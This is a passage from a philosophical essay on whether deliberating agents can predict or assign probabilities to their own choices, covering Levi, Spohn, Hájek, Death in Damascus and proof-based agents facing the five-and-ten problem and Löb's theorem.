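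She answers with cases in which the certainty comes from somebody else. In one, a woman is deliberating about whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her very well, tells her that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to be confident of it. She may even begin to make plans around it. But the decision is momentous, and she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend predicts she will. As she gradually comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget what her friend told her. If anything, her progress should make her more confident that her friend was right.

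In a more fanciful case, a man who struggles to keep up his morning walks pays the neuroscientists to ensure that he will decide to walk every day at 7.30. He is confident they will succeed. One cold morning he looks at the weather and his warm coffee, and decides before 7.30 to stay on the couch. He still expects the neuroscientists to change his mind somehow. At 7.30 he thinks he may as well go, and goes. If the opponent says that the man really decided when he paid the fee, it is hard to explain how he could have decided against walking that morning.

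The walk shows that a man can expect a decision and make it while remaining aware of that expectation. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, since he barely weighs anything at 7.30, and the example may persuade mainly because of the neuroscientists. The adoption case involves real weighing, but an opponent can question whether a friend's word makes anyone completely certain. Pereboom's condition rules out only certainty, so he could accept that the woman deliberates while she is 95 per cent sure. Whether people can sensibly assign such numbers to their own options is a separate dispute. Together, the two cases considerably weaken Taylor's stronger claim that a deliberator can't even believe that she will take a particular option.

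Taylor's question about the point of deliberating also has an answer. The woman is deliberating to settle what to do, not to find out what will happen, which she already believes she knows. Her friend's prediction will come true only because she settles what to do.

### When the prediction and the reasons disagree

Hieronymi suspects that philosophers have focused too much on unhappy cases, in which people predict that they will do something they think they should not do. Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He might make a bet that he loses if he doesn't write it, or he might decline the invitation. Either way, he plans around his future decision as if someone else were going to make it.

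Two versions of an example from the philosopher Stephen White suggest that a person can confidently predict their own behaviour without being evasive. Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret, and he is almost certain that he will reveal it eventually because he is bad at keeping secrets. In one version, he reveals it now to impress a popular crowd. In the other, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do much more damage. Only the first Pierre seems to be taking advantage of his own weakness. Both make the same prediction, so the prediction can't be what is wrong with the first Pierre's behaviour.

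### What has to depend on what

Deliberation more plausibly requires believing that an action depends on one's decision, but this condition needs to be stated more carefully. Kapitan mentions a compulsive truth-teller who, like the woman with the phobia of spiders, would do the thing if he chose to but can't bring himself to choose it. He knows this, so he doesn't deliberate about lying to his best friend.

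Pereboom's efficacy condition handles the truth-teller case better than a condition about choosing, because it starts with the agent's judgement of what is best, which comes before the choice. Even if the truth-teller concluded that a lie would be best, perhaps to protect his friend from a murderer, he would still tell the truth. His deliberation therefore has no effect on whether he lies.

The condition also clarifies a case on which Kapitan and Hieronymi seem to disagree. Before Nadia looks at the other 32 flavours, she rules out chocolate because she dislikes it and it gives her a rash. Kapitan says that chocolate isn't an open alternative for her, since she already believes that these facts will prevent her from choosing it. But if she came to judge chocolate best, nothing would stop her from ordering it. In Hieronymi's terms, she is certain that she won't have chocolate, but whether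 she has it still depends on her decision. She needs little deliberation because all her reasons count against it.

### A report that the comparison never reads

The three-action program has no beliefs about its own deliberation, but it satisfies a version of the efficacy condition because its output depends on its evaluations in the required way. An engineer can also give it something that resembles a confident prediction by reading the code, working out that the program will output B, and storing the message "You will output B" in memory that the comparison never reads.

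The program now contains a correct and reliable report of its output before it has evaluated anything. When it runs, it still carries out all three evaluations and outputs B. It would also output B if the engineer deleted the report, but it would output nothing if she deleted the comparison and left the report. If the values had favoured C, a reliable engineer would have stored a different report.

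After the first evaluation, A is the stored action and the program has two more values to compute, with or without the report. Whether the comparison is finished depends on which steps the program has carried out. The system can have information about its output before then, because that information can come from outside the comparison.

A critic could fairly object that a message nobody reads is nothing like being certain, because people rely on what they are certain of. The engineer can answer by letting another part of the system use the report. Suppose A, B and C are dishes and the program controls a kitchen robot. One part of the system reads the report and heats the oven for dish B while another part is still comparing the dishes. The system now relies on the report in its preparations, much as the woman makes plans around the adoption, and the comparison goes on as before.

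Suppose the engineer now adds an instruction to stop comparing and output whichever action the report names. The program will then output B without evaluating the values 4, 7 and 5, and it would output A if the report named A. A person can make the same mistake with a trusted prediction, for example by signing the adoption papers just because her friend said that she would. Taylor and Ginet were right that someone who uses a prediction in this way has no deliberating left to do. But neither the program nor the woman has to use it this way, and the man on his couch was fully aware of the neuroscientists' promise when he decided to get up.

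## Can an agent assign probabilities to the options it is weighing?

The woman thinking about adopting a child could be 95 per cent sure that she would do it and still be deliberating. Some decision theorists object to her being 95 per cent sure as well as to her being certain. They hold that a person choosing among several acts should have no credence at all about which she will perform. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up this view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

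Defenders of deterministic choice say that an agent is normally uncertain about its decision until it has decided. Credences are the obvious way to describe this uncertainty, such as 0.7 for B and 0.3 for the other two actions together. If Levi is right, an onlooker can assign such credences to the agent's options, but the agent should not do so while it is choosing.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

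Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. If she is choosing between red and white wine, the weak thesis rules out her being certain she will choose red, while the strong thesis also rules out her thinking she is 70 per cent likely to choose it.

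Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, states the weak thesis a little differently. He calls something a *serious possibility* for an agent if none of her full beliefs rule it out, and he requires her to treat every option as a serious possibility. He still allows an option to have a probability of 0, because something with a probability of 0 can be a serious possibility. For example, if someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads would settle at one half is 1, but a sequence in which it never settles is logically possible, and nobody has to rule it out. Levi also allows the agent to be certain that she will take one option or another, since this leaves open which one.

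According to Levi's strong thesis, an agent cannot assign a probability to any single option it is weighing, or to any group of options smaller than the whole list. If the three-action program had beliefs, it could give "A, B or C" a probability of 1 but could not give any probability to "B" or to "A or C".

The adoption case and the case of the man on his couch give some reason to doubt the weak thesis. Most of the literature is about the strong thesis, which would rule out putting a number on even a slight leaning.

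### Numbers that the ranking doesn't use

Wolfgang Spohn proposed the principle of "no probabilities for acts" in 1976. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he says that his main reason was always parsimony. A model of a decision should contain only what the agent needs to rank her options, and she doesn't need to know how likely she is to take each one.

For example, suppose an engineer gives the three-action program credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 that it will output A, B and C. The values of the actions are still 4, 7 and 5, so the program still outputs B. If she changes the credences to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it outputs B again. Once the program has found that B is best, it can predict that it will output B, but by then the prediction can't help it choose.

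The first set of credences gives an average value of 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.2. For someone who doesn't know what the program will do, this is a reasonable estimate of how well things will go. It doesn't help the program choose among A, B and C, but an estimate like it can help with an earlier choice.

Suppose the program must first either accept a guaranteed 6 or go on to a second stage, where it will choose among A, B and C. To value going on, it has to predict its own later choice, so the probabilities it assigns to its own acts do affect how it ranks its options. If it expects to output B, going on is worth 7, and it should go on. If it has a fault that makes it output A half the time, going on is worth only 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, and it should accept the 6.

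That is consistent with Spohn, who applies his principle only to the acts "presently at issue". He sees no difficulty in predicting one's future acts, and notes that doing so relies on predicting the situation in which one will be choosing. When the program reaches the second stage, A, B and C become the acts at issue, and the program no longer uses its earlier prediction to compare them. A chess program that looks several moves ahead works similarly. It estimates what it would play later to value a move now, but it goes through its present moves one by one.

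Spohn also excludes acts that an agent can only try to perform, acts she deliberately chooses by a random method, and cases of weak will, so his principle is narrower than the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" suggests.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that credences could exist even if they had no part in decisions. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In standard decision theory, a person's preferences about events outside her control don't affect her choice. For example, how much she would like it to rain doesn't help her decide whether to take an umbrella, because her choice doesn't affect whether it rains. But nobody infers from this that she has no preference about the rain.

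This seems a good answer to Spohn's stronger remarks. In 1977 he wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd for a person to have subjective probabilities for things under her control. Parsimony is a reason to leave such probabilities out of a model, but it doesn't show that people lack them or that having them is irrational.

### Betting on one's own act

Levi's best-known argument relies on a standard way of measuring credences. If someone would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, her *betting rate* on rain is 0.7, and many theorists take that to be her credence. Levi asked what happens when the bet is on something she is deciding whether to do.

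Suppose act a is worth 5 to an agent and act b is worth 3. She can pay P for a bet that pays 10 if she does a. She chooses her act and whether to buy the bet at the same time, so she has four options.

| | She takes the bet | She declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| She does a | 15 − P | 5 |
| She does b | 3 − P | 3 |

If the price is 9, taking the bet and doing a is worth 6, which is more than any of the alternatives. The same combination is best at every price below 10, and at exactly 10 she breaks even. She is therefore willing to pay the full value of the prize, and her betting rate on a is 10/10 = 1. Levi's argument continues:

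1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do a.
2. So b is no longer a serious possibility for her.
3. By the weak thesis, b is then not one of her options.
4. So a is the only option she has.

A principle such as "choose the better act" is supposed to rule out some of the things an agent could do. If her only option is a, there is nothing to rule out. If she had credences about her options, the same would be true of every choice, because those credences would remove the worse acts before she could apply any principle to them. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she has such credences.

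Levi's 2007 position allows that a person could have credences about her own options without contradiction. She could coherently regard herself as having only one option. She could also have credences about her options and never use them to calculate expected values, in which case he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no function. His position is mainly about what credences are for, so it is considerably milder than a claim that they are impossible.

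### What the bet measures

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the bet *and do a* differs from being willing to buy the bet. Suppose the woman has to buy it now and act later, and her credence that she will do a is 0.8. The bet's expected return is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she should refuse to pay 9. She would pay nearly 10 only if she were nearly certain that she would do a.

Levi answers that such doubts have no place in his example. An option is something the agent believes she will do if she chooses it. Since "take the bet and do a" is on her list, she must believe that she would do a if she chose that combination. If she is deciding only about the bet, and regards a as something that may or may not happen, she can have a credence of 0.8. But then she isn't deliberating about a, so no deliberation crowds out the prediction.

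Levi is right about his own example, but his answer also shows why the price of 10 is poor evidence of what the agent believes. She will pay 9 for the bet because she can make sure it pays.

Rabinowicz defines a fair bet as one that the agent would be equally ready to buy or sell at the same price. Suppose the woman sells the bet on a instead, so that she receives P now and must pay 10 if she does a. She would then do b and end up with 3 + P, which is better than the 5 she would get by refusing if P is more than 2. She would buy the bet at any price below 10 and sell it at any price above 2, so there is no single fair price from which to infer her credence.

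Bets on b give equally odd results. If a bet costs P and pays 10 when she does b, taking it and doing b is worth 13 − P, which is more than 5 at any price below 8. Her highest buying prices would give betting rates of 1 for a and 0.8 for b, although she can't do both. If the bet on b paid only 2, she would pay nothing for it. These prices measure how large a reward she would need to change her act.

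Spohn's 1977 betting argument uses this. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, a bet on an act is attractive if the net gain is large enough to put that act at the top of the agent's ranking, whatever the ratio of price to prize. Spohn concluded that an agent has no betting rate for an act they are still deliberating about, and therefore no credence that they will perform it.

Hájek accepts that the bets don't work, but he blames betting as a method of measuring probabilities. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he might lie awake worrying about the money. Because the bet could affect whether he falls asleep, it is a poor measure of how confident he was before the offer. It doesn't follow that he had no opinion then.

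Levi says that his argument depends on treating credences as betting rates. Someone who defines credences by betting has good reason to accept his conclusion or Spohn's. For anyone else, the example shows only that betting is a bad way to find out how likely a person thinks she is to do something she controls.

### Certain of choosing well, but not of what to choose

The woman in Levi's example already knows that a is worth 5 and b is worth 3, so she has little left to deliberate about. The three-action program is in that position only after step 3. Halfway through, it has stored B but still has to evaluate C.

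Suppose the program is also certain that it will output the action with the highest value. It still can't infer that it will output B, because C might be worth 9. C remains a serious possibility until the value function returns 5 for C. Before then, the program could have a credence of 0.7 in outputting B while being completely confident in its own procedure.

Hájek makes the general point against Levi that an agent can be certain she will choose rationally without being certain what she will choose, and she may be deliberating to find out. Levi could reply that he means an ideally rational agent, who sees the values of all her options at once. But such an agent has no need to deliberate, and Hájek suggests that the thesis should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

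He also questions whether a rational agent should be certain of her own rationality. Her evidence for it is never conclusive, and she may be tired or distracted when she has to choose. Either objection blocks the step from having credences about one's options to being certain of the best one. The first matters more for deterministic agents, because their uncertainty about their own decisions can come entirely from calculations they haven't finished.

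### Credences that vanish at seven o'clock

The strong thesis also has strange consequences. At noon, a diner assigns a probability of one half to choosing red wine that evening. Levi and Spohn allow this because she isn't yet deliberating. When she starts to think about the wine at seven, the thesis requires her to assign no probability at all to choosing red. A few minutes later she has chosen, and she can be nearly certain of her choice.

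Hájek points out that this conflicts with the usual Bayesian account of belief, in which people should revise their credences by a fixed rule when they receive evidence. The diner received no evidence at seven that would explain why she lost her credence.

The gap also extends to other beliefs. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he gives a probability of 0.3 to her being worried, he is committed to giving 0.3 to his going to Iraq. The strong thesis therefore rules out his having any credence about whether she will be worried.

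Hájek thinks that people do assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate. Someone choosing between jobs at two universities may learn that one of them has raised its offer by $10,000. She hasn't decided yet, but it is natural for her to think that she is now more likely to go there.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. (DARC is Hájek's abbreviation for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. The same is true of her opinions about anything that depends on the butler's guilt, such as whether he will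 strike again. Liu and Price conclude that a theory with no room for these gaps describes real reasoners poorly, because all of them need time to take in evidence.

This largely answers the complaint that credence gaps are bizarre. But Marple doesn't have to have a gap. She could keep 75 per cent as a provisional credence, and might have to use it if the police needed an answer soon. Liu and Price allow for this when they say that one could flag the old credence instead of deleting it. They also recognise that Marple has new evidence and the diner doesn't, so they need a further explanation of what is special about deliberating over one's own acts.

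### Beliefs that grow into decisions

The philosopher James Joyce thinks that deliberation requires credences about one's own acts. In papers from 2002 and 2007, he agrees with Spohn that such credences shouldn't affect how an agent ranks the options, and he considers "I will probably do A, so I should do A" bad reasoning. But he thinks these credences are part of the process by which a person comes to act. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) discusses these papers at length.

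Joyce builds on Velleman's idea that a decision is a belief that makes itself true, and lets that belief come in degrees. While a person deliberates, her confidence that she will choose an option rises when the option looks better and falls when it looks worse. The diner might start at 0.5 for red wine, move to 0.8 when she remembers that she has ordered beef, and reach 1 as she makes up her mind. In Joyce's view, her confidence that she will choose red supplies evidence for itself, because it helps to bring the choice about. He therefore distinguishes it from wishful thinking, such as becoming more confident of sunshine because she wants a picnic.

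He concludes that a deliberating agent can legitimately ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do, and calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*. Fernandes's objection to Velleman, that a belief isn't justified just because forming it would make it true, is a problem for this thesis too.

Liu and Price argue that the dispute between Joyce and Levi is mostly about words. Joyce would say the diner partially believes that she will choose red, while others would say she has partly formed an intention to choose it. They trace the second way of speaking to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that whether we perform an act is something "within our power to make true or false", rather than something we are trying to discover. On both descriptions, the diner doesn't settle what she will choose by studying her past orders.

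They also doubt that self-fulfilment explains why she can ignore those orders. If a coin has "The result is Heads" written on its heads side and "The result is Tails" on its tails side, whichever sentence lands face up is bound to be true. People can still have good evidence beforehand about how the coin will land, and they would be foolish to ignore it.

Liu and Price prefer an explanation based on *transparency*, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. When someone asks a man whether he believes it is raining, he normally looks out of the window instead of examining his own mind. He answers a question about his belief by answering one about the weather. Similarly, he normally answers "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do.

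Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He can answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After his predictions have been wrong all week, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. He can't answer the second question separately this time, because he can only settle what to expect by deciding whether to order.

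Liu and Price defend one part of the crowding-out thesis, that someone deciding whether to do something can't also treat whether he will do it as a question for evidence. They accept that he can have credences that come from his own tentative deliberation, and that the phone in his pocket could predict his order from his past purchases. But they say the phone isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision.

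Hieronymi's man on the couch is a harder case for Liu and Price than the phone, since he had good evidence that he would decide to walk and was still aware of that evidence when he decided. They could say that his expectation was like the phone's prediction and lay outside the part of him that was deciding. But it was his own belief, and he was thinking about it. If any prediction that persists through deliberation counts as outside the agent, the thesis becomes true by definition.

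They acknowledge that much depends on definitions. Whether the kitchen robot assigned a probability to an option it was weighing depends on whether "the robot" means the whole machine, including the part that read the report, or only the part that was making the comparison.

### Resolving to do something difficult

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek's opponents have a better motive than he recognises. Choosing a wine is too easy a decision to show this motive, so she uses an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking about training for a marathon, and in the past she has kept about 30 per cent of her resolutions to exercise. If she believes she will keep this one, she goes against her evidence. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train.

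Vavova compares the runner with someone who is fit enough to run but has to win a place in a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance of success. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But unlike winning a lottery, keeping up the training is up to the runner. If she thinks of her training as she would the draw, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause her own failure. Vavova sees the same problem for women considering a career in philosophy, who know from the statistics how many women leave the field.

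Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. A smoker who wants to quit needs to know how often people fail, so she can get support and avoid starting her attempt during a stressful month. But Vavova thinks such figures have a different significance for the person deliberating. She tentatively suggests that the runner could have a lower credence in failure than the statistics indicate, or could treat the statistics as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

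The first suggestion is hard to accept. The 30 per cent comes from earlier resolutions that were also up to the runner, so the figure already reflects her freedom to keep them. She has reason to expect a better result this time only if something relevant has changed, such as her now having a training partner.

The marathon is also a doubtful example of crowding out. Levi and Spohn both allow people to predict their future acts, and her training consists of months of future runs. Today she is deciding whether to sign up, and the chance that she will give up in March matters to that decision, just as the fault in the second stage mattered to the program's first choice. Professor Procrastinate made the same kind of prediction about his review.

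It may still be wrong for the runner to treat her own later weakness as something outside her control. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people can sometimes use self-predictions in deliberation, but that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some independent weight for people who expect to fall short of them. On that view, the runner can consider her record when she decides whether to sign up, but it isn't the only thing that counts.

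### Death in Damascus

Spohn says he has never seen a decision rule that judges acts by their probabilities. Most choices give no reason to use one, but a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978 does. A traveller must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are extremely reliable, has already predicted where she will go and arranged to wait for her there. If she goes to the other city, she survives. She values survival at 10 and death at 0.

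*Causal decision theory* values an act by what it would bring about, given the agent's credences about everything her act can't affect. The traveller can't affect where Death is waiting, because he has already made his arrangements. But her credence about where he is depends on where she thinks she will go. Let p be her credence that she will go to Damascus. If she treats Death's prediction as certain to be correct, p is also her credence that he is in Damascus. She would survive in whichever city he is not in, so going to Aleppo is worth 10p and going to Damascus is worth 10(1 − p).

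| Credence p that she will go to Damascus | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

The more she expects to go to Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa. The two look equally good only when p, her probability of going to Damascus, is 0.5.

Brian Skyrms's (1990) model of deliberation can handle such cases. The agent starts with credences about her options and uses them to calculate what each option is worth. She then raises her credence in the options that do better than her present undecided state, and calculates again. In a simple version for the traveller, p would change in each round by one fortieth of the difference between the two values. If she starts at 0.9, the difference is 8, so p falls by 0.2 to 0.7. The next difference is 4, which takes p to 0.6. It then falls to 0.55 and keeps approaching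 0.5. Frank Arntzenius (2008) built a decision theory on this idea, in which rational deliberation can end with the agent's credences divided between two acts.

Hájek cites both theories against Spohn. In both, deliberation consists largely of revising one's credences about one's present options. A program that followed the traveller's rule would be a formal agent that predicts its *present* choice, whereas the two-stage program predicted only its later one.

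Neither Spohn nor Levi has to accept the example as it stands. Spohn's principle implies that an act has no causes within the agent's own model of her decision, so it can be evidence only about its effects. Death's arrangements aren't an effect of the traveller's choice, so in such a model the thought of going to Damascus gives her no evidence about where he is. This protects the principle, but it makes her ignore how often Death is right, which is the most important thing she knows about him.

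Levi objects to such stories because their descriptions already contain probabilities for the agent's acts. Some equations from Rabinowicz show how that can happen. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.9 that Death is in whichever city she goes to. Suppose she also has a credence of 0.9 that she will go to whichever city he is in. If q is her credence that Death is in Damascus, then

`p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)`

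`q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)`

The only solution is p = q = 0.5. If she accepts the figures for Death's reliability in both directions, she is committed to a credence of 0.5 in going to Damascus before she has compared the cities. Levi concludes that problems of this kind aren't proper decision problems. Someone who thinks a person could really face a good predictor will be more inclined to give up the strong thesis.

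*Evidential decision theory* avoids using p here because it values each act by how well things are likely to go *given that* the agent performs it. With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the traveller has a 10 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so both are worth 1. Richard Jeffrey's original version of the theory did need probabilities for acts, because it defined the probability of B given A as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Rabinowicz and Hájek point out that one can take the conditional probability as basic instead. The traveller can then know how likely she is to survive if she goes to Aleppo, without having any credence about whether she will go.

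Some arguments in game theory also give players probabilities for their own acts. Robert Aumann's argument for a solution called correlated equilibrium assumes that the players share prior probabilities for every combination of their acts, so each player has probabilities for her own. Theorists also often assume that all the players know that all of them are rational, which would let a player rule out some of her own acts in advance. Rabinowicz thinks that game theory could usually use weaker assumptions, because a player needs to believe that the *others* are rational, but can work out her best act without assuming that she will perform it. He is less sure that Aumann's argument could do without the shared probabilities.

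The traveller needs a credence about her own act because Death's location is correlated with that act. The values 4, 7 and 5 in the three-action program have no such connection with its output, so the program can compare them without any credence about what it will do. Skyrms's procedure is just as deterministic as the program. An engineer who knows the rule and the starting value of 0.9 can calculate every later value of p, and none of them is the chance of a random event. A value of 0.55 is a measure of how far the traveller's deliberation has got. It also doesn't determine which road she should take, and at 0.5 the two cities are tied, so she needs some further way of choosing between them.

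## What goes wrong when an agent reasons from proofs about its own action?

The three-action program never has to reason about itself. Its value function processes descriptions of A, B and C, which leave out the program that will choose among them, just as McCarthy's approximate situations leave out the workings of John's brain. But a program needs a fuller model if its opponent is a copy of it or has read its code, because it then can't predict what an action would lead to without considering what its own code does.

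A deterministic program that knows its own code may be able to prove that it won't output C. With the weak "if" from the Idle Argument, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. So once the program has proved that it won't output C, it can also prove both "If I output C, the result is worth a million" and "If I output C, the result is worth nothing," and neither statement helps it to value C.

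Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call a counterfactual *counterpossible* when its "if" clause is logically impossible. A deterministic program will select exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it selected another seems ill-defined, yet the program has to answer that question to choose.

The program could avoid this by editing its own output, as the engineer edited the value of C. It would set its output to each action in turn and calculate the effects, which is roughly what causal decision theory recommends. Soares and Fallenstein object that this goes wrong when the world contains the same program twice. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that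 changes only its own output treats the copy's output as fixed. If its credence that the copy will cooperate is p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is. The copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

Many decision theorists defend defecting here, but Soares and Fallenstein think the real alternatives were a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because identical programs can't act differently. To discover this, a program has to work out what its own output implies about its copy's output, which it can try to do by proving theorems.

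### "Could" as a search for proofs

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), a LessWrong post, describes a program that chooses this way. A function called world() calls another function, agent(), and returns a number for how well things turned out. The agent can read the code of both functions. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "If agent() returns this action, then world() returns this number." It then returns the action for which it has proved the highest number.

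Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the player to also take a second box, which always contains $1,000. In the code, the prediction is another call to agent(). The program can therefore prove that returning "one box" yields 1,000,000 and that returning "both boxes" yields 1,000, so it returns "one box".

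The first half of the statement about both boxes is false, since the program never takes both. The method still works, for a reason Slepnev called "very weird". The program makes the first half of the other statement true by acting on it, so that statement has to be right. Suppose the program had also proved that taking both boxes yields a billion, by first proving that it won't take both. It would then have taken both, and the proof would have led to a false conclusion. This can't happen if the axioms of arithmetic prove only true statements.

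Under this procedure, "The program could have taken both boxes" means that the program derived a result for that action and would have taken both boxes if that result had been the best. Like Yudkowsky's "fizzbin" search, the procedure runs on a deterministic machine without consulting any facts about what is physically possible, but unlike that search, it can have perfect information about its own code. Slepnev pointed out that the method explains only counterfactuals about the agent itself and would fail if one agent used it to reason about another.

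The billion-dollar argument also has a gap. It shows that the program won't find a proof that makes a rejected action look too good, because the program would take that action and refute the proof. But if a proof makes an action look too bad, the program won't take the action, so it won't refute the proof.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the danger with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10.

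Suppose the agent looks for proofs of "If I take this bill, I get this much" and picks the bill with the higher payoff. Suppose also that it somehow proves these two statements:

- If I take the $5, I get $5.
- If I take the $10, I get $0.

The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5, which makes both statements true. The agent got $5, and the second statement is vacuously true because the agent didn't take the $10. Checking the proof again would reveal no error. Demski and Garrabrant call proofs and counterfactuals like these *spurious*.

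So far this shows only that a spurious proof would do no violence to the facts. To show that one exists, Demski and Garrabrant use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley.)

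Löb's theorem is about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express statements about what it can prove. One might hope that for every statement P it could also prove "If P is provable, then P is true." Löb showed that it can do this only when it can already prove P:

`If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", then the system proves P.`

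For example, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* considers the statement "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, this amounts to "If 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5." If arithmetic could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove even this modest claim about its own reliability.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L, defined as "If L is provable, then P." If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two it can prove P. If the system can also prove "If P is provable, then P," it can conclude that if L is provable, P is true. This conclusion is L itself, so the system has proved L and can therefore prove P.

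### How the spurious proof comes about

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives a precise model in which this happens. The program can ask an oracle whether any given statement is provable. For each bill, it tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which the oracle answers yes. Suppose it tests 5 first for the $5 bill, and 0 first for the $10 bill. The argument then runs like this:

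1. Suppose arithmetic can prove that the program won't take the $10.
2. Then arithmetic can also prove "If the program takes the $10, it gets $0", because a conditional with a disproved first half is provable.
3. The program tests 0 first for the $10, so it stores 0.
4. The program stores 5 for the $5, since that payoff is provable from the code of the world and it tests 5 first.
5. The program therefore takes the $5 and not the $10.
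6. So if arithmetic can prove that the program won't take the $10, the program won't take it.
7. Everything up to this point follows from the code, so arithmetic can prove step 6 itself.
8. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that the program won't take the $10.

The supposition in step 1 turns out to be correct, and the program takes the $5. More computing power won't help, because the oracle already supplies every theorem the program queries.

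Step 3 requires representing in arithmetic the order in which the program tests payoffs. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous. If the program tested 10 first for the $10 bill, it would store the correct payoff and take the $10, even though the bills would be the same.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gives an earlier example in which the agent doesn't search for proofs itself. Another program gives it a proof that some action is best, and the agent checks the proof before acting on it. This program searches only for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that anything else pays at most 5, although action 2 would really pay 10. By the same use of Löb's theorem, it finds one. The agent verifies the proof and takes action 1. So a program that offers only valid proofs can still lead an agent to a bad choice.

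This can also happen without a badly chosen adviser. An agent that tries short proofs first will normally find the honest ones, because proving that a $10 bill is worth $10 is easy. But Slepnev points out that if action 2 yields its payoff of 10 only after a long calculation, an honest proof has to work through that calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it relies on the agent never taking action 2, so it may be shorter.

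### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy known as the *chicken rule*, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into a program with three instructions:

1. If arithmetic proves that you won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

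In the example with the two bills, suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the program won't take the $10. The first instruction would then make the program take it, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, no such proof exists, and the program goes on to the second instruction. There it can prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, the two results together would prove that it won't take the $10, because the bill can't pay both amounts. Since that can't be proved, the program finds only the payoff of 10 and takes the $10.

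The chicken rule is the defiant program from the discussion of prediction, applied to the program's own proofs about what it will do. The red and green box can falsify a prediction only after somebody enters one, but a program with the chicken rule never has to act against a proof, because the rule prevents that proof from existing.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader called Shmi found the rule pointless. Shmi argued that an agent that examines its own algorithm and sees that it takes the $10 has nothing more to consider, and that an agent that would take the $5 is a different agent. Nesov replied that the examination might find that the agent takes the $5. A program needs a response to each possible finding, and the response need not agree with the finding. Shmi thought the solution was a better tool for analysing the algorithm. That would help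 if the analysis were mistaken, but in the five-and-ten problem it correctly finds that the program takes the $5, and the program does so because of the analysis.

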